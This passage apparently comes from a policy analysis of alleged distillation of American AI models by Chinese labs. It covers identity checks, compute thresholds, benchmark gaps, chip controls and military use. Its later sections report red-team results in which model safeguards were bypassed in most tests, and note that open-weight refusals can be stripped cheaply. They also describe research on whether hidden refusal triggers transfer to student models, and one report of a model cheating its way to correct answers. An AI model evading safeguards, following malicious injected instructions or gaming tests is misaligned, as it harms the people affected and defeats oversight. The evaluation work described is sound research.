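
Identity checks and longer logs also burden people who have copied nothing. Honest customers have to trust an AI company with an identity document and a picture of their face. The people whom resellers recruit face a worse risk, because criminals can reuse their scans to open fraudulent bank accounts or make deepfakes. Keeping logs for longer also reduces privacy. Some customers can arrange for OpenAI to keep none of their text, which protects confidential work but leaves the company nothing to search if it later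 suspects a campaign. By default, OpenAI keeps text for 30 days, which is shorter than the 45-day campaign that Anthropic described in June.

Checks that worked perfectly would also shut out legitimate researchers. Most of the researchers in Zhang's survey were at institutions in places such as China, and 116 of the 187 papers had passed peer review. Some of the papers' results may come from a different model than the one named. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers offer academic discounts, support joint projects in which collaborators in permitted countries run the queries, and provide a simple way to check a model's identity. These measures could draw researchers away from resellers, but the discounts would also give fraudsters more reason to pose as academics.

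### Checks by cloud companies

Proposals to make cloud companies verify their customers mostly concern rented computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes an influential 2023 proposal by Egan and Heim. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cloud companies would record who owns each customer, who runs it and what it plans to use the computers for. The paper cites Executive Order 14110 as a precedent. Under that order, the US government sought identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

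Some versions would apply only above a certain amount of computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, would have cloud companies refuse unverified customers the amounts needed to train frontier models. Distillation can fall far below such a limit. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in training at six times the model's parameters times the tokens it trains on. For a model with 32 billion parameters and 13 million copied answers of 2,000 tokens each, that gives

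$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (26 \times 10^{9}) \approx 5 \times 10^{21}$$

The revoked order's main reporting threshold was 10²⁶ operations, about 20,000 times what this job requires. A thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would finish the job in about three and a half hours. A customer could also split larger jobs among several cloud companies, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) concludes that audits would probably need a way for those companies to share information.

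Checks on people who buy model access through cloud platforms would be more directly relevant to copying. The US agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare their records to find copying campaigns spread across all of them. Competitors would then have to share information about their customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. A reseller could also still sell the conversations it had already recorded to anyone it chose.

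## How far copying narrows the gap between American and Chinese models

People who know the industry well disagree about how much American models' answers have helped Chinese developers. The three US agencies wrote in September 2026 that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy, as quoted by the news site CyberScoop. They also said the campaigns had narrowed the performance gap and cut Chinese research and computing costs, according to ExecutiveGov. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Anthropic makes the slightly weaker claim that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company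 CrowdStrike, calls distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security.

The best argument for the agencies' view is the companies' alleged behavior. If the accusations are right, they spent almost two years buying accounts and building software to route requests around bans, and they continued after Anthropic had named three of them and sanctions had become a real risk. Companies short of staff and computing power would be unlikely to do this without expecting a benefit. But the answers are very cheap, and a developer of a large model would gladly pay a few hundred thousand dollars for a small improvement. The effort therefore shows that the companies expected some benefit but is weak evidence of its size.

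### The case for copying as one input among several

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, has made the most detailed sceptical case. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his response in Interconnects to Anthropic's February accusations, he accepted that Chinese laboratories copy and that it helps them. But he doubted that it was a crucial factor in their post-training, the stage that turns a basic language model into one that can follow instructions, reason and use tools. He thought the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek were too few to affect its next model noticeably, and guessed that they came from a small team's experiment that most of the company did not know about.

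Lambert assumed that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for the two companies together. Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples totaled about 20 billion tokens, so this much text could improve a model meaningfully. But in the SERA experiments, a coding agent wrote only about 220 tokens per request, because each request covers one small step of a job. At that rate, the two companies' 16.4 million exchanges would contain 3.6 billion tokens of Claude's writing, about a hundredth of Lambert's upper figure. Anthropic has published the number of exchanges but not their length, so outsiders cannot tell which estimate is closer.

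Lambert's main argument is that copying cannot replace reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a growing share of a model's final performance. The model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing power. Copied answers are useful earlier, as a first set of examples to start from. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A Chinese laboratory could collect some answers to similar problems from American models, train on them, and then do the long work of filtering data and reinforcement learning itself. He thinks this might save a few months in one field.

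Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has argued the opposite, that reinforcement learning makes copying more valuable because the American model can grade the attempts. Lambert replied in *Open models recap*, a podcast with Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect, that having the strongest American models grade the tens of millions of attempts in a large training run would be far too slow and expensive.

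The expense may be less of an obstacle than he suggests. If a grader read a 40,000-token record of each attempt at $3 per million tokens, which is what Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost, grading 20 to 40 million attempts would cost $2.4 million to $4.8 million, plus a little for the grades. A stronger model would probably cost several times more, but a company training a model with trillions of parameters might still pay. The number of requests is a bigger problem. Twenty million requests would exceed five of the eight totals that Anthropic has published for Chinese campaigns, and every request would have to get past its monitors. Thompson's mechanism is real, since grading produced large gains in Hong's experiments with a small student model, but there is no published evidence that anyone has used it on the scale of a flagship model's training.

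Lambert and Brand also point out that anyone can download the best Chinese models and train on their answers, including their full reasoning. If that were enough to match them, many developers would have done it. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as early training data for its Inkling model. Lambert rates Inkling's scores as decent but short of the frontier. The example shows that copied answers are not enough, though a company trying to catch up quickly could still need them.

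Lambert and Brand list other reasons for China's progress. They believe Chinese laboratories have far more computing power than they did one model generation ago, partly from smuggled chips and partly from chips rented in countries such as Malaysia. The laboratories have fewer customers to serve, which frees more chips for training. They have begun to buy training data from specialist suppliers, and Lambert suspects they get more for each dollar than American companies do. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

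Lambert builds open models and wants distillation to stay legal, so he isn't neutral. He also bases his argument partly on what open researchers can reproduce, and he admits that Chinese laboratories may have ways of using a strong teacher model's answers that open researchers haven't discovered.

### What benchmark scores can settle

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. SCSP uses it to compare the best American and Chinese models at several dates, and estimates most of the values by eye from a chart. The last row comes from a separate, later comparison.

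| Date | American lead | Copying alleged for the period |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 26 points | None by the agencies, whose account starts in late 2024 |
| January 2025 | about 3 points (142 against 139) | A DeepSeek campaign, then a few months old |
| November 2025 | about 9 points | Campaigns by several companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba |
| Mid-2026 | 5 points (Claude Fable 5 at 163, Kimi K3 at 158) | Anthropic's largest totals, mostly from May to July |

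The best American score rose by 21 points in the roughly 17 months between the January 2025 and mid-2026 rows, or about 1.2 points a month. At that pace, a 5-point lead equals about four months. This fits Lambert's estimate in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the lead had shrunk from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

The timing does not fit the agencies' account well. Most of the narrowing happened between September 2023 and January 2025, and the campaigns they describe began only near the end of that period. The American lead then grew from 3 points to 9 during 2025, while several companies were allegedly copying at scale. Some copying probably happened earlier. Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. Even so, anyone who argues that copying is the main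 cause has to explain why the gap closed fastest before the big campaigns and widened during them.

Copying might narrow the gap between American and Chinese models even when the measured gap grows. American companies may have sped up in 2025, and without copying the gap might have grown to 15 points instead of 9. The effect of copying is the difference between a Chinese model's score and the score it would have had without the copied answers, but a benchmark can measure only the first. The measured gap also depends on timing, because the lead changes whenever either side releases a model. A comparison made the week before an American release can look very different from one made the week after. SCSP itself warns that convergence "does not establish causation" and credits Chinese companies with real engineering gains.

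In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot of both copying Anthropic's model and using banned Nvidia chips, according to *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. If both charges are true, Kimi K3's score reflects both copied answers and extra computing power, and the index cannot measure how much each contributed.

The gap may also be larger in ordinary work than on benchmarks. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories put more effort into scoring well on benchmarks because young companies need the attention. Brand, who used K3 for programming, found that it wrote simpler and more readable code than OpenAI's models but missed unusual cases that theirs caught. According to CyberScoop, Moonshot concedes on its website that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

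Comparing scores by subject would be a better test than comparing total scores. If copying drives Chinese progress, Chinese models' scores should rise soonest in the skills that the alleged campaigns targeted, such as programming with tools, and lag in subjects where the American models refuse to answer. The test would still be imperfect, because companies presumably also work hardest themselves on the skills they most want to copy.

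### The dispute over Kimi K3

The agencies say Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Moonshot denies that the model's gains came from distillation. In July, it told National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, which determines how information flows through the network.

Lambert thinks K3 probably learned little from Fable 5 because the two came out so close together. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes months to train, so Moonshot must have done most of the work before Fable 5 came out. It could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last stages of training, but a few weeks could be enough for those. Lambert says that sets of fine-tuning examples have typically held about a million prompts, and Anthropic alleges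 that Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. The agencies could therefore be right that Fable 5's answers went into K3, even if Lambert is right that they made little difference.

In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. DeepSeek launched its upgraded V4.1-Flash on 17 October, about six weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. If the report is accurate, a developer can collect answers, train on them and ship an update in about six weeks. However, updating an existing model is a much smaller job than building a new flagship, and the report relies on unnamed sources and cites no published logs.

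Outsiders can partly test Moonshot's claim about architecture. They can study the design in K3's published files and train small models with the old and new designs on the same data. If the models with the new design learned faster, that would confirm that Moonshot's engineers had improved the architecture. It wouldn't show where K3's training data came from, because a better design makes any data more useful, including copied answers. K3's gains could also have come mainly from architecture even if Moonshot trained it on some of Claude's answers.

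### What Chinese documents describe

On 17 November Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. According to The Straits Times, which carried the report, distillation from American models has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Unlike the providers' account records, the documents Reuters reviewed come from the people who did the distilling.

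In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents that work together on programming problems.

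The papers Reuters cites are good evidence that Chinese researchers train on answers from American models, since the researchers say so under their own names. The papers support the agencies' larger claim only weakly. The examples Reuters gives involve thousands of answers, and two of the three train models much smaller than a flagship. None measures how far behind the Chinese model would have been without those answers. Reuters also looked specifically for distillation, and did not report how many papers on training don't use American models or how common distillation is in American papers.

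GPT-4o, one of the teachers in the February 2026 paper, was almost two years old when the paper appeared. The work may have started much earlier, but the choice fits Lambert's observation that the newest and strongest model is often not the best teacher. He says that one of the best open sets of reasoning examples still uses answers from QwQ-32B, an old Qwen model, because replacing them with answers from stronger models has repeatedly failed to help. If he is right, blocking access to the latest Claude or GPT would hinder copying less than a provider might expect.

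Chinese government documents encourage distillation for industry but do not tell companies to copy American models. In January 2026, eight agencies issued a policy package that supports distillation as a way to put cheaper AI into factories. A factory can use a small model distilled from Qwen as easily as one distilled from GPT, so the policy does little to show whether China relies on American models.

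### The delays of November 2026

Nine days later Reuters published a second investigation, this time based on people with inside knowledge. Reuters reported a claim that safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5. In the full text in Boursorama's *Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*, one source said that Moonshot had slowed down because data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had become harder to get, and that it had begun extracting data from Google's and Meta's models instead.

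Anthropic said on 12 October that its new defences had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99%. This cut comes close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one factor and leaves the rest alone. Losing copied answers should cause serious delays if they were central to Chinese development, while releases should continue roughly on schedule if they were a small supplement. GLM-5.5 was late, which favours the view that they were central, but several other things changed at the same time.

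The most important was the US rule of 19 November, which restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. It took effect only a week before the Reuters report, so it probably explains little of why GLM-5.5, due that month, was still unfinished. Some data centres might have restricted access in advance, but existing operators had 90 days to apply for licences. The rule explains the delays that the sources predict much better. Z.AI had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the source who blamed the safeguards said the rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations thought Kimi K4 might slip to around mid-2027 if the company lost all its overseas computing.

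If the year-end date was a revised target, these dates suggest that Z.AI had slipped by roughly one or two months before the chip rule. The safeguards caused only part of that delay, perhaps a few weeks. That is noticeable when the American lead is about four months, but it is less than one would expect from losing the "core" of a development strategy. The estimate may also understate how much copying helped, because Z.AI would have collected some answers before the safeguards improved.

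Copiers could also switch to other teacher models. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, The Information's sources said Anthropic's defences had pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. A company that switches from Claude to Astra or Gemini might lose a month rebuilding its methods and then carry on as before. The experiment therefore tested the loss of one preferred teacher, and nobody yet knows what losing all of them would do.

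The pattern of releases also doesn't match the usual account of what copying is for. In Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards to affect intermediate releases first, because these depend mostly on post-training. He expects limits on computing to affect new flagships, which need long runs of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage. But Moonshot released an intermediate model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, and Z.AI released another, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. The flagship was late. It has 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model GLM-5.4 builds on, which has 750 billion. Chan may still be right if the intermediate models used Astra's answers or older data from Claude. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says Z.AI tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Still,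 the simplest reading is that training a very large model took longer than planned.

GLM-5.4 is some evidence for the sceptics. Z.AI attributes the model's performance to a new design. If that is true, the company improved its models during the weeks when copying from Claude was hardest.

Two people told Reuters that GLM-5.5 was late, but only one blamed the safeguards, and only one said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot. An insider's admission that a company depended on copied answers is more believable because it is damaging. But an insider might also rather blame an American company's defences than a failed training run, and readers can't know whether any of these people worked on the models.

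### Copied answers and computer chips

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in 2022 to slow China's AI development. When Chinese models kept improving, critics took this as proof that the restrictions had failed. *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion piece in Hindustan Times, made this argument about GLM-4.5, which could run on just eight of the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China. Anthropic replied in February 2026 that copying had hidden the restrictions' effect. It argued that Chinese models looked like evidence of innovation under pressure, but that part of their ability came from American models developed without chip restrictions.

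Copied answers can certainly replace some computing. Suppose a developer wants its model to learn from a correct solution to a hard problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt. The developer can have the model keep trying and save a success, which takes on average

$$\frac{1}{p}$$

attempts. At 1% that is 100 attempts, and the developer has to pay for the chips that run them. A stronger American model might solve the problem on the first or second try, on the provider's chips. A former Alibaba engineer described the attraction to Reuters in similar terms, as making one expensive query do repeated work. Lambert adds that buying answers through an API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors, and that companies everywhere do it when they can't get enough computing of their own.

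The formula also shows why the saving should shrink as Chinese models improve. Once a model solves half the problems on its own, a copied solution replaces only two attempts. The copier then has to find harder problems, which fits Lambert's view that copying is now most useful in new fields.

Anthropic also argues that copying at scale requires advanced chips, so distillation strengthens the case for restricting them. This is true only in a limited sense, because the American provider's chips generate the answers and training on those answers is a small part of the work. The computing needed to train a given model rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text, and even Lambert's upper estimate of 400 billion tokens is 4% of a hypothetical training set of 10 trillion. Chips matter far more for the pretraining that must come before distillation and the reinforcement learning that comes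 after it. Without a strong base model, a Chinese company would get a much weaker model from the same answers.

An invented example shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose a certain level of performance takes 100 units of computing without copied answers and 70 with them. If chip restrictions limit a company to 80 units, it can reach that level only by copying, and copying defeats the restrictions. If the government lowers the limit to 60 units, the company cannot reach it even by copying. If the limit stays at 80 but the provider blocks copying, the company also falls short. Restrictions on chips and defences against copying can each make the other more effective.

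How much copying weakens the chip controls depends on how much computing it saves (the difference between 100 and 70), and the two camps disagree about that. If copying saves very little, it can't explain how much Chinese models improved under the restrictions, and Anthropic's reply to the critics fails. If it saves a great deal, limiting chips alone will accomplish less. The critics, meanwhile, can't attribute Chinese progress to home-grown efficiency without allowing for the overseas chips that Lambert and Brand mention. The restrictions may have seemed weak partly because companies found ways around them.

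Chips also determine what a company can do with a finished model. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that in 2025 the chip shortage hit hardest when customers tried to use Chinese models. Moonshot publicly acknowledged that Kimi K2 was very slow after its release. Releasing the model's parameters let companies with more chips run it for others. Copied answers can raise a model's benchmark scores, but they don't help a company serve millions of users unless it secretly forwards their requests to Claude.

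The coming year may separate the effects of computing and copied answers better than November did. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Voice of America that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than their rivals on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese processors. If computing is the main constraint, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind the other two in 2027. If copied answers matter more, every company that loses access to them should slow down, whatever chips it uses. The comparison won't be clean, since the source on GLM-5.5 expects the chip rule to delay Z.AI too. Lin reports that Chan expects the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term but thinks Chinese companies could eventually become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

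### Whether a copier can take the lead

A company that does nothing but copy has to wait for the leader to release a model, then collect answers, train and release its own. If the leader improves by g points a month and the copier needs L months, the copier trails by about

$$g \times L$$

points even if it copies perfectly. At 1.2 points a month and a delay of four months, that is about 5 points, which happens to match the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. The match doesn't show that K3 is a copy, because a company that did all its own research could also be four months behind.

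A copier has to add something of its own to surpass the models it copies. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to good internal distillation from Opus. He thinks it unlikely but possible that a Chinese model could surpass its American teachers in the same way. A copier can also combine teachers, learning programming from one and mathematics from another, and then use reinforcement learning to surpass all of them on problems with checkable answers. In the SERA experiments, a student matched a much larger teacher on a single codebase after training on 8,000 examples.

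This is most plausible in narrow fields where the follower does serious work of its own. It is much harder where nobody has solved the problem yet, because there is no answer to copy. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned in their own paper that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. An engineer at Moonshot, whom Lambert quotes, said that catching up costs less than pushing the frontier. A company that took the lead would lose that advantage and have to pay for its own failed experiments.

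American companies can also withhold their best models. Lambert says they already produce training data with models they never release, and Brand expects the most advanced models to become less widely available. A copier can't learn directly from a model it can't query, but it can still learn from the weaker models on sale.

### What copying does to the leader's investment

A company spends billions on a new model partly because it can charge more until someone else offers an equally good one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns an extra $2.5 billion a month until a rival catches up. A six-month lead earns $15 billion, which more than covers the development cost, but a three-month lead earns only $7.5 billion. If copying shortens leads like this, it could discourage the research that copiers depend on, leaving everyone with worse models.

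But copying may account for only part of the shorter lead. If the rival would have caught up in three and a half months without copying, stopping the copying would not make the investment profitable. A company might also respond to closer competition by investing more, because it would lose most of its customers if it fell behind.

There is little direct evidence on investment. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Kimi K3's release added to a fall in technology shares, and that the Nasdaq index lost 1.4% that Friday. The sell-off had already begun, and investors had reason to worry about a strong free competitor regardless of how Moonshot had trained it.

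Large American investors in AI also disagree about how serious the threat is. According to Caixin Global (2026), Nvidia's chief executive published a letter in July, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. The letter defended distillation as an essential technique and asked for narrow legal remedies against unlawful extraction. Nvidia and Meta have an interest in defending distillation, because Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains models and Meta used distillation throughout the training of its open Muse Glimmer model. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more directly on charging for access to a model that nobody else can match.

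A leading laboratory could protect its investment by offering its best models only inside its own products rather than through an API. Lambert thinks strong competition, partly from cheaper Chinese models, may push some companies to do this. But he considers the API too fundamental a product for any leading laboratory to give up soon.

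## Safety limits and military use of copied models

American companies and officials object to copying on safety grounds as well as commercial ones. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It warned that foreign laboratories could then build these unprotected abilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. In the White House memo of April 2026, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the presidential adviser Michael Kratsios went further, writing that distillation campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models.

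### Which safeguards an answer can carry

The provider of a service like Claude trains the model to refuse some requests, runs separate filters on requests and replies, and monitors accounts for signs of misuse. A copier receives only text, so the copy lacks the provider's filters and monitoring without anyone having to remove them. Anthropic's claim is therefore true of those two safeguards. It is much less clear whether the trained refusals pass to the student model.

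The copied text may contain few refusals. Suppose a copier sends 13 million programming requests and Claude refuses one in a thousand. The copier gets 13,000 refusals and will probably delete them, because they contain no code. The new model is then trained without any examples of how Claude handles a harmful request.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested an artificial kind of refusal, in which teacher models refused almost every time a hidden trigger appeared in a prompt. Students that imitated the teachers' text inherited little of this. Those trained on the teachers' probabilities for each token could inherit substantially more, presumably because the probabilities show a leaning towards refusal even when the text does not. Copiers who use an API usually get only text, so this result favours Anthropic. But a secret trigger is much rarer than harmful requests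 in general, and students did inherit broader traits. They picked up some of the teachers' behaviour on benchmarks even when they trained only on number sequences the teachers had written.

A teacher's caution may be one of those broader traits. In *Imprinting* (2026), some teachers accepted a risk of harm to people for practical gain and others avoided it. All of them correctly answered the same reasoning and knowledge questions, and students trained on those answers moved towards their teacher's attitude to risk. A model copied from Claude might therefore pick up some of Claude's caution from ordinary answers. However, the students were choosing between options in a dilemma, which is very different from refusing to help with a weapon.

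Distillation can also weaken the student's existing refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that students from several model families got better at harmless tasks but also became more likely to help with harmful ones. Prompt templates, the fixed text placed around each request, made the damage worse. The experiments trained only a small set of added parameters, so the effect on a fully trained commercial model could be larger or smaller. An American company that distils its own large model into a small one faces the same problem.

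The company can repair the damage with further safety training, which does not require Claude. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers made a teacher model so prone to refusal that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless requests. They then passed its safety behaviour to student models without making them refuse harmless requests. The result held for four models.

Anthropic is probably right that copying a model from its text outputs alone transfers few of its refusals. But whether the finished model refuses harmful requests depends mostly on what its developer does after the copying.

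### Tests of the accused companies' models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Commerce Department. In its latest evaluation of a DeepSeek model, CAISI (2026) measured only the ability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, not its safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) does cover safeguards, as does *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI produced with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

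Researchers outside government have tried harder to break the safeguards. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes attacks on the safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), also from FAR.AI, describes attacks on those of Moonshot's newer model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 by Anthropic researchers.

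| Model | Tester | Month in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Struppek and colleagues | May | Safeguards failed in 98% to 100% of adversarial tests |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | July | Performance on safeguards and security was "mixed" |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | July | Safeguards did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues | September | Simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time |
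| Kimi K3.1 Pro | *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* | November | Helped with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, and up to 99.4% when testers used a bypass |

These tests did not include Alibaba's Qwen. The Kimi K3.1 Pro result is the most informative because it distinguishes having safeguards from having robust ones. The model's refusals work on people who simply ask, which fits what Moonshot told the BBC about its internal tests, according to *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez*, a Romanian news report by Știrile ProTV. But the refusals fail when someone makes a modest effort to get round them. If Moonshot copied Claude, the resulting model had brittle safeguards rather than none.

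None of these results shows that distillation made the safeguards weak. The tests included no version of Kimi or GLM trained without answers from American models, and the comparisons with American models are uneven. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of the closed American models to measure the models' full abilities, so the test did not compare the safeguards that customers of each country's models encounter. Fasano and colleagues report that their bypasses failed against "safeguarded Claude models", but Claude's customers face Anthropic's filters as well as trained refusals, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets only the trained refusals. That comparison would show a gap even if both companies had trained equally good refusals.

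An American open-weight model is a fairer comparison for DeepSeek. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes a 2025 evaluation in which CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. CAISI found that software agents built on DeepSeek were about 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. Comparing DeepSeek with gpt-oss alone would remove the advantage of outside filters, but OpenAI may also have done more safety training, which could explain a difference.

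Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers have given safety work less priority. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of 857 models (3.6%) from nine Chinese companies, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run tests without publishing them, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Still, a company that neglects safety training will release a poorly protected model whether or not it copied another company's model.

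DeepSeek has been able to add limits to its models when it wanted to. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found censorship in the models, and Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to write politically acceptable replies. If that is true, distillation helped add censorship during the same period that it supposedly removed safety limits.

### State and military use

Anthropic's warning about military use depends on Chinese state bodies using models that contain copied abilities. It would apply even if those models kept their safeguards, because an army that has a model's parameters can retrain it to remove the safeguards, and many military tasks would not trigger a refusal.

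SCSP finds documented state use and research involving DeepSeek and Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot, which do not establish that a state body ran either company's model. SCSP says the documented government uses cluster in 2025 and 2026, after DeepSeek released R1. Its diagram shows a path from a reseller's customer to a copied model and on to state systems, but SCSP says it has not traced that whole chain for every model.

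The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Unit 61716 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on a DeepSeek model. CNAS presents this as an already visible consequence of distillation. The case shows military interest in DeepSeek, but not how much of the system's usefulness came from American models' answers. The unit might have found a DeepSeek model built without those answers good enough for the job.

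In other cases the copying and the military work are part of the same project. PLA Unit 96941, a cyberwarfare unit, distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to process and summarise sensitive military source code, according to SiliconANGLE's August 2026 account of Reuters' findings. The resulting small model could run on Chinese military networks, so the unit did not have to send its code to an American company. Researchers at the North University of China, which reportedly has close ties to weapons manufacturers, used Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a system that classifies social media posts. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a project at Xidian University that used OpenAI's InstructGPT and involved a partner from the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. The foundation notes that some of the distillation it describes may not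 have been adversarial.

These projects are firmer evidence than the DeepSeek case because the researchers used American models directly to build military or security tools. But the projects are modest. InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 date from 2022, Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model in its family, and models that anyone can download can easily summarise code or sort posts. The projects show that Chinese military researchers use distillation, but not that the 2026 campaigns gave the PLA an ability it would otherwise lack.

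### Copies that nobody can recall

Most of the accused companies have released models with open weights, so anyone who downloads them can use any abilities the companies copied. While a model stays on its developer's computers, the developer can close accounts, improve its filters or withdraw the model, and a government can order it to. Once people have downloaded the parameters, none of these measures affects their copies. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this loss of control as permanent, because users can remove the safeguards, pass copies on and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

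A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (2026) estimates that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 takes only a few thousand dollars of computing. The committees also stress that people adapt and rename downloaded models and build them into other products, which makes the copies harder to find than a piece of banned equipment. Beijing has the same problem as Washington, because it can stop the next release but cannot recall a model from computers in other countries, including those of its opponents.

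Criminals already use these models. The security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker behind breaches at several large South Korean banks used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Neither account establishes whether copied answers contributed to DeepSeek's hacking ability.

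Users can strip refusals out of an open model, so a developer who wants a safer one has to limit what the model can do. Moonshot says it removed cyber-related material from the data and practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures, and the model still did better than its predecessor. Alibaba took the surer step of not releasing the parameters of its newest Qwen flagship.

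GLM-5.3 came out before these changes. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the offensive tasks in tests by the security firm Irregular.

### The same risk without copying

An open-weight model that a company built without copying another would carry the same risk as a copied one with the same abilities. Hackers could download it just as easily, remove its refusals for the same few thousand dollars and run it where nobody could see. UK AISI's warning applies to any open-weight model with dangerous abilities, however it was made. On this view, Anthropic's safety argument is about open release, which stopping distillation would address only indirectly.

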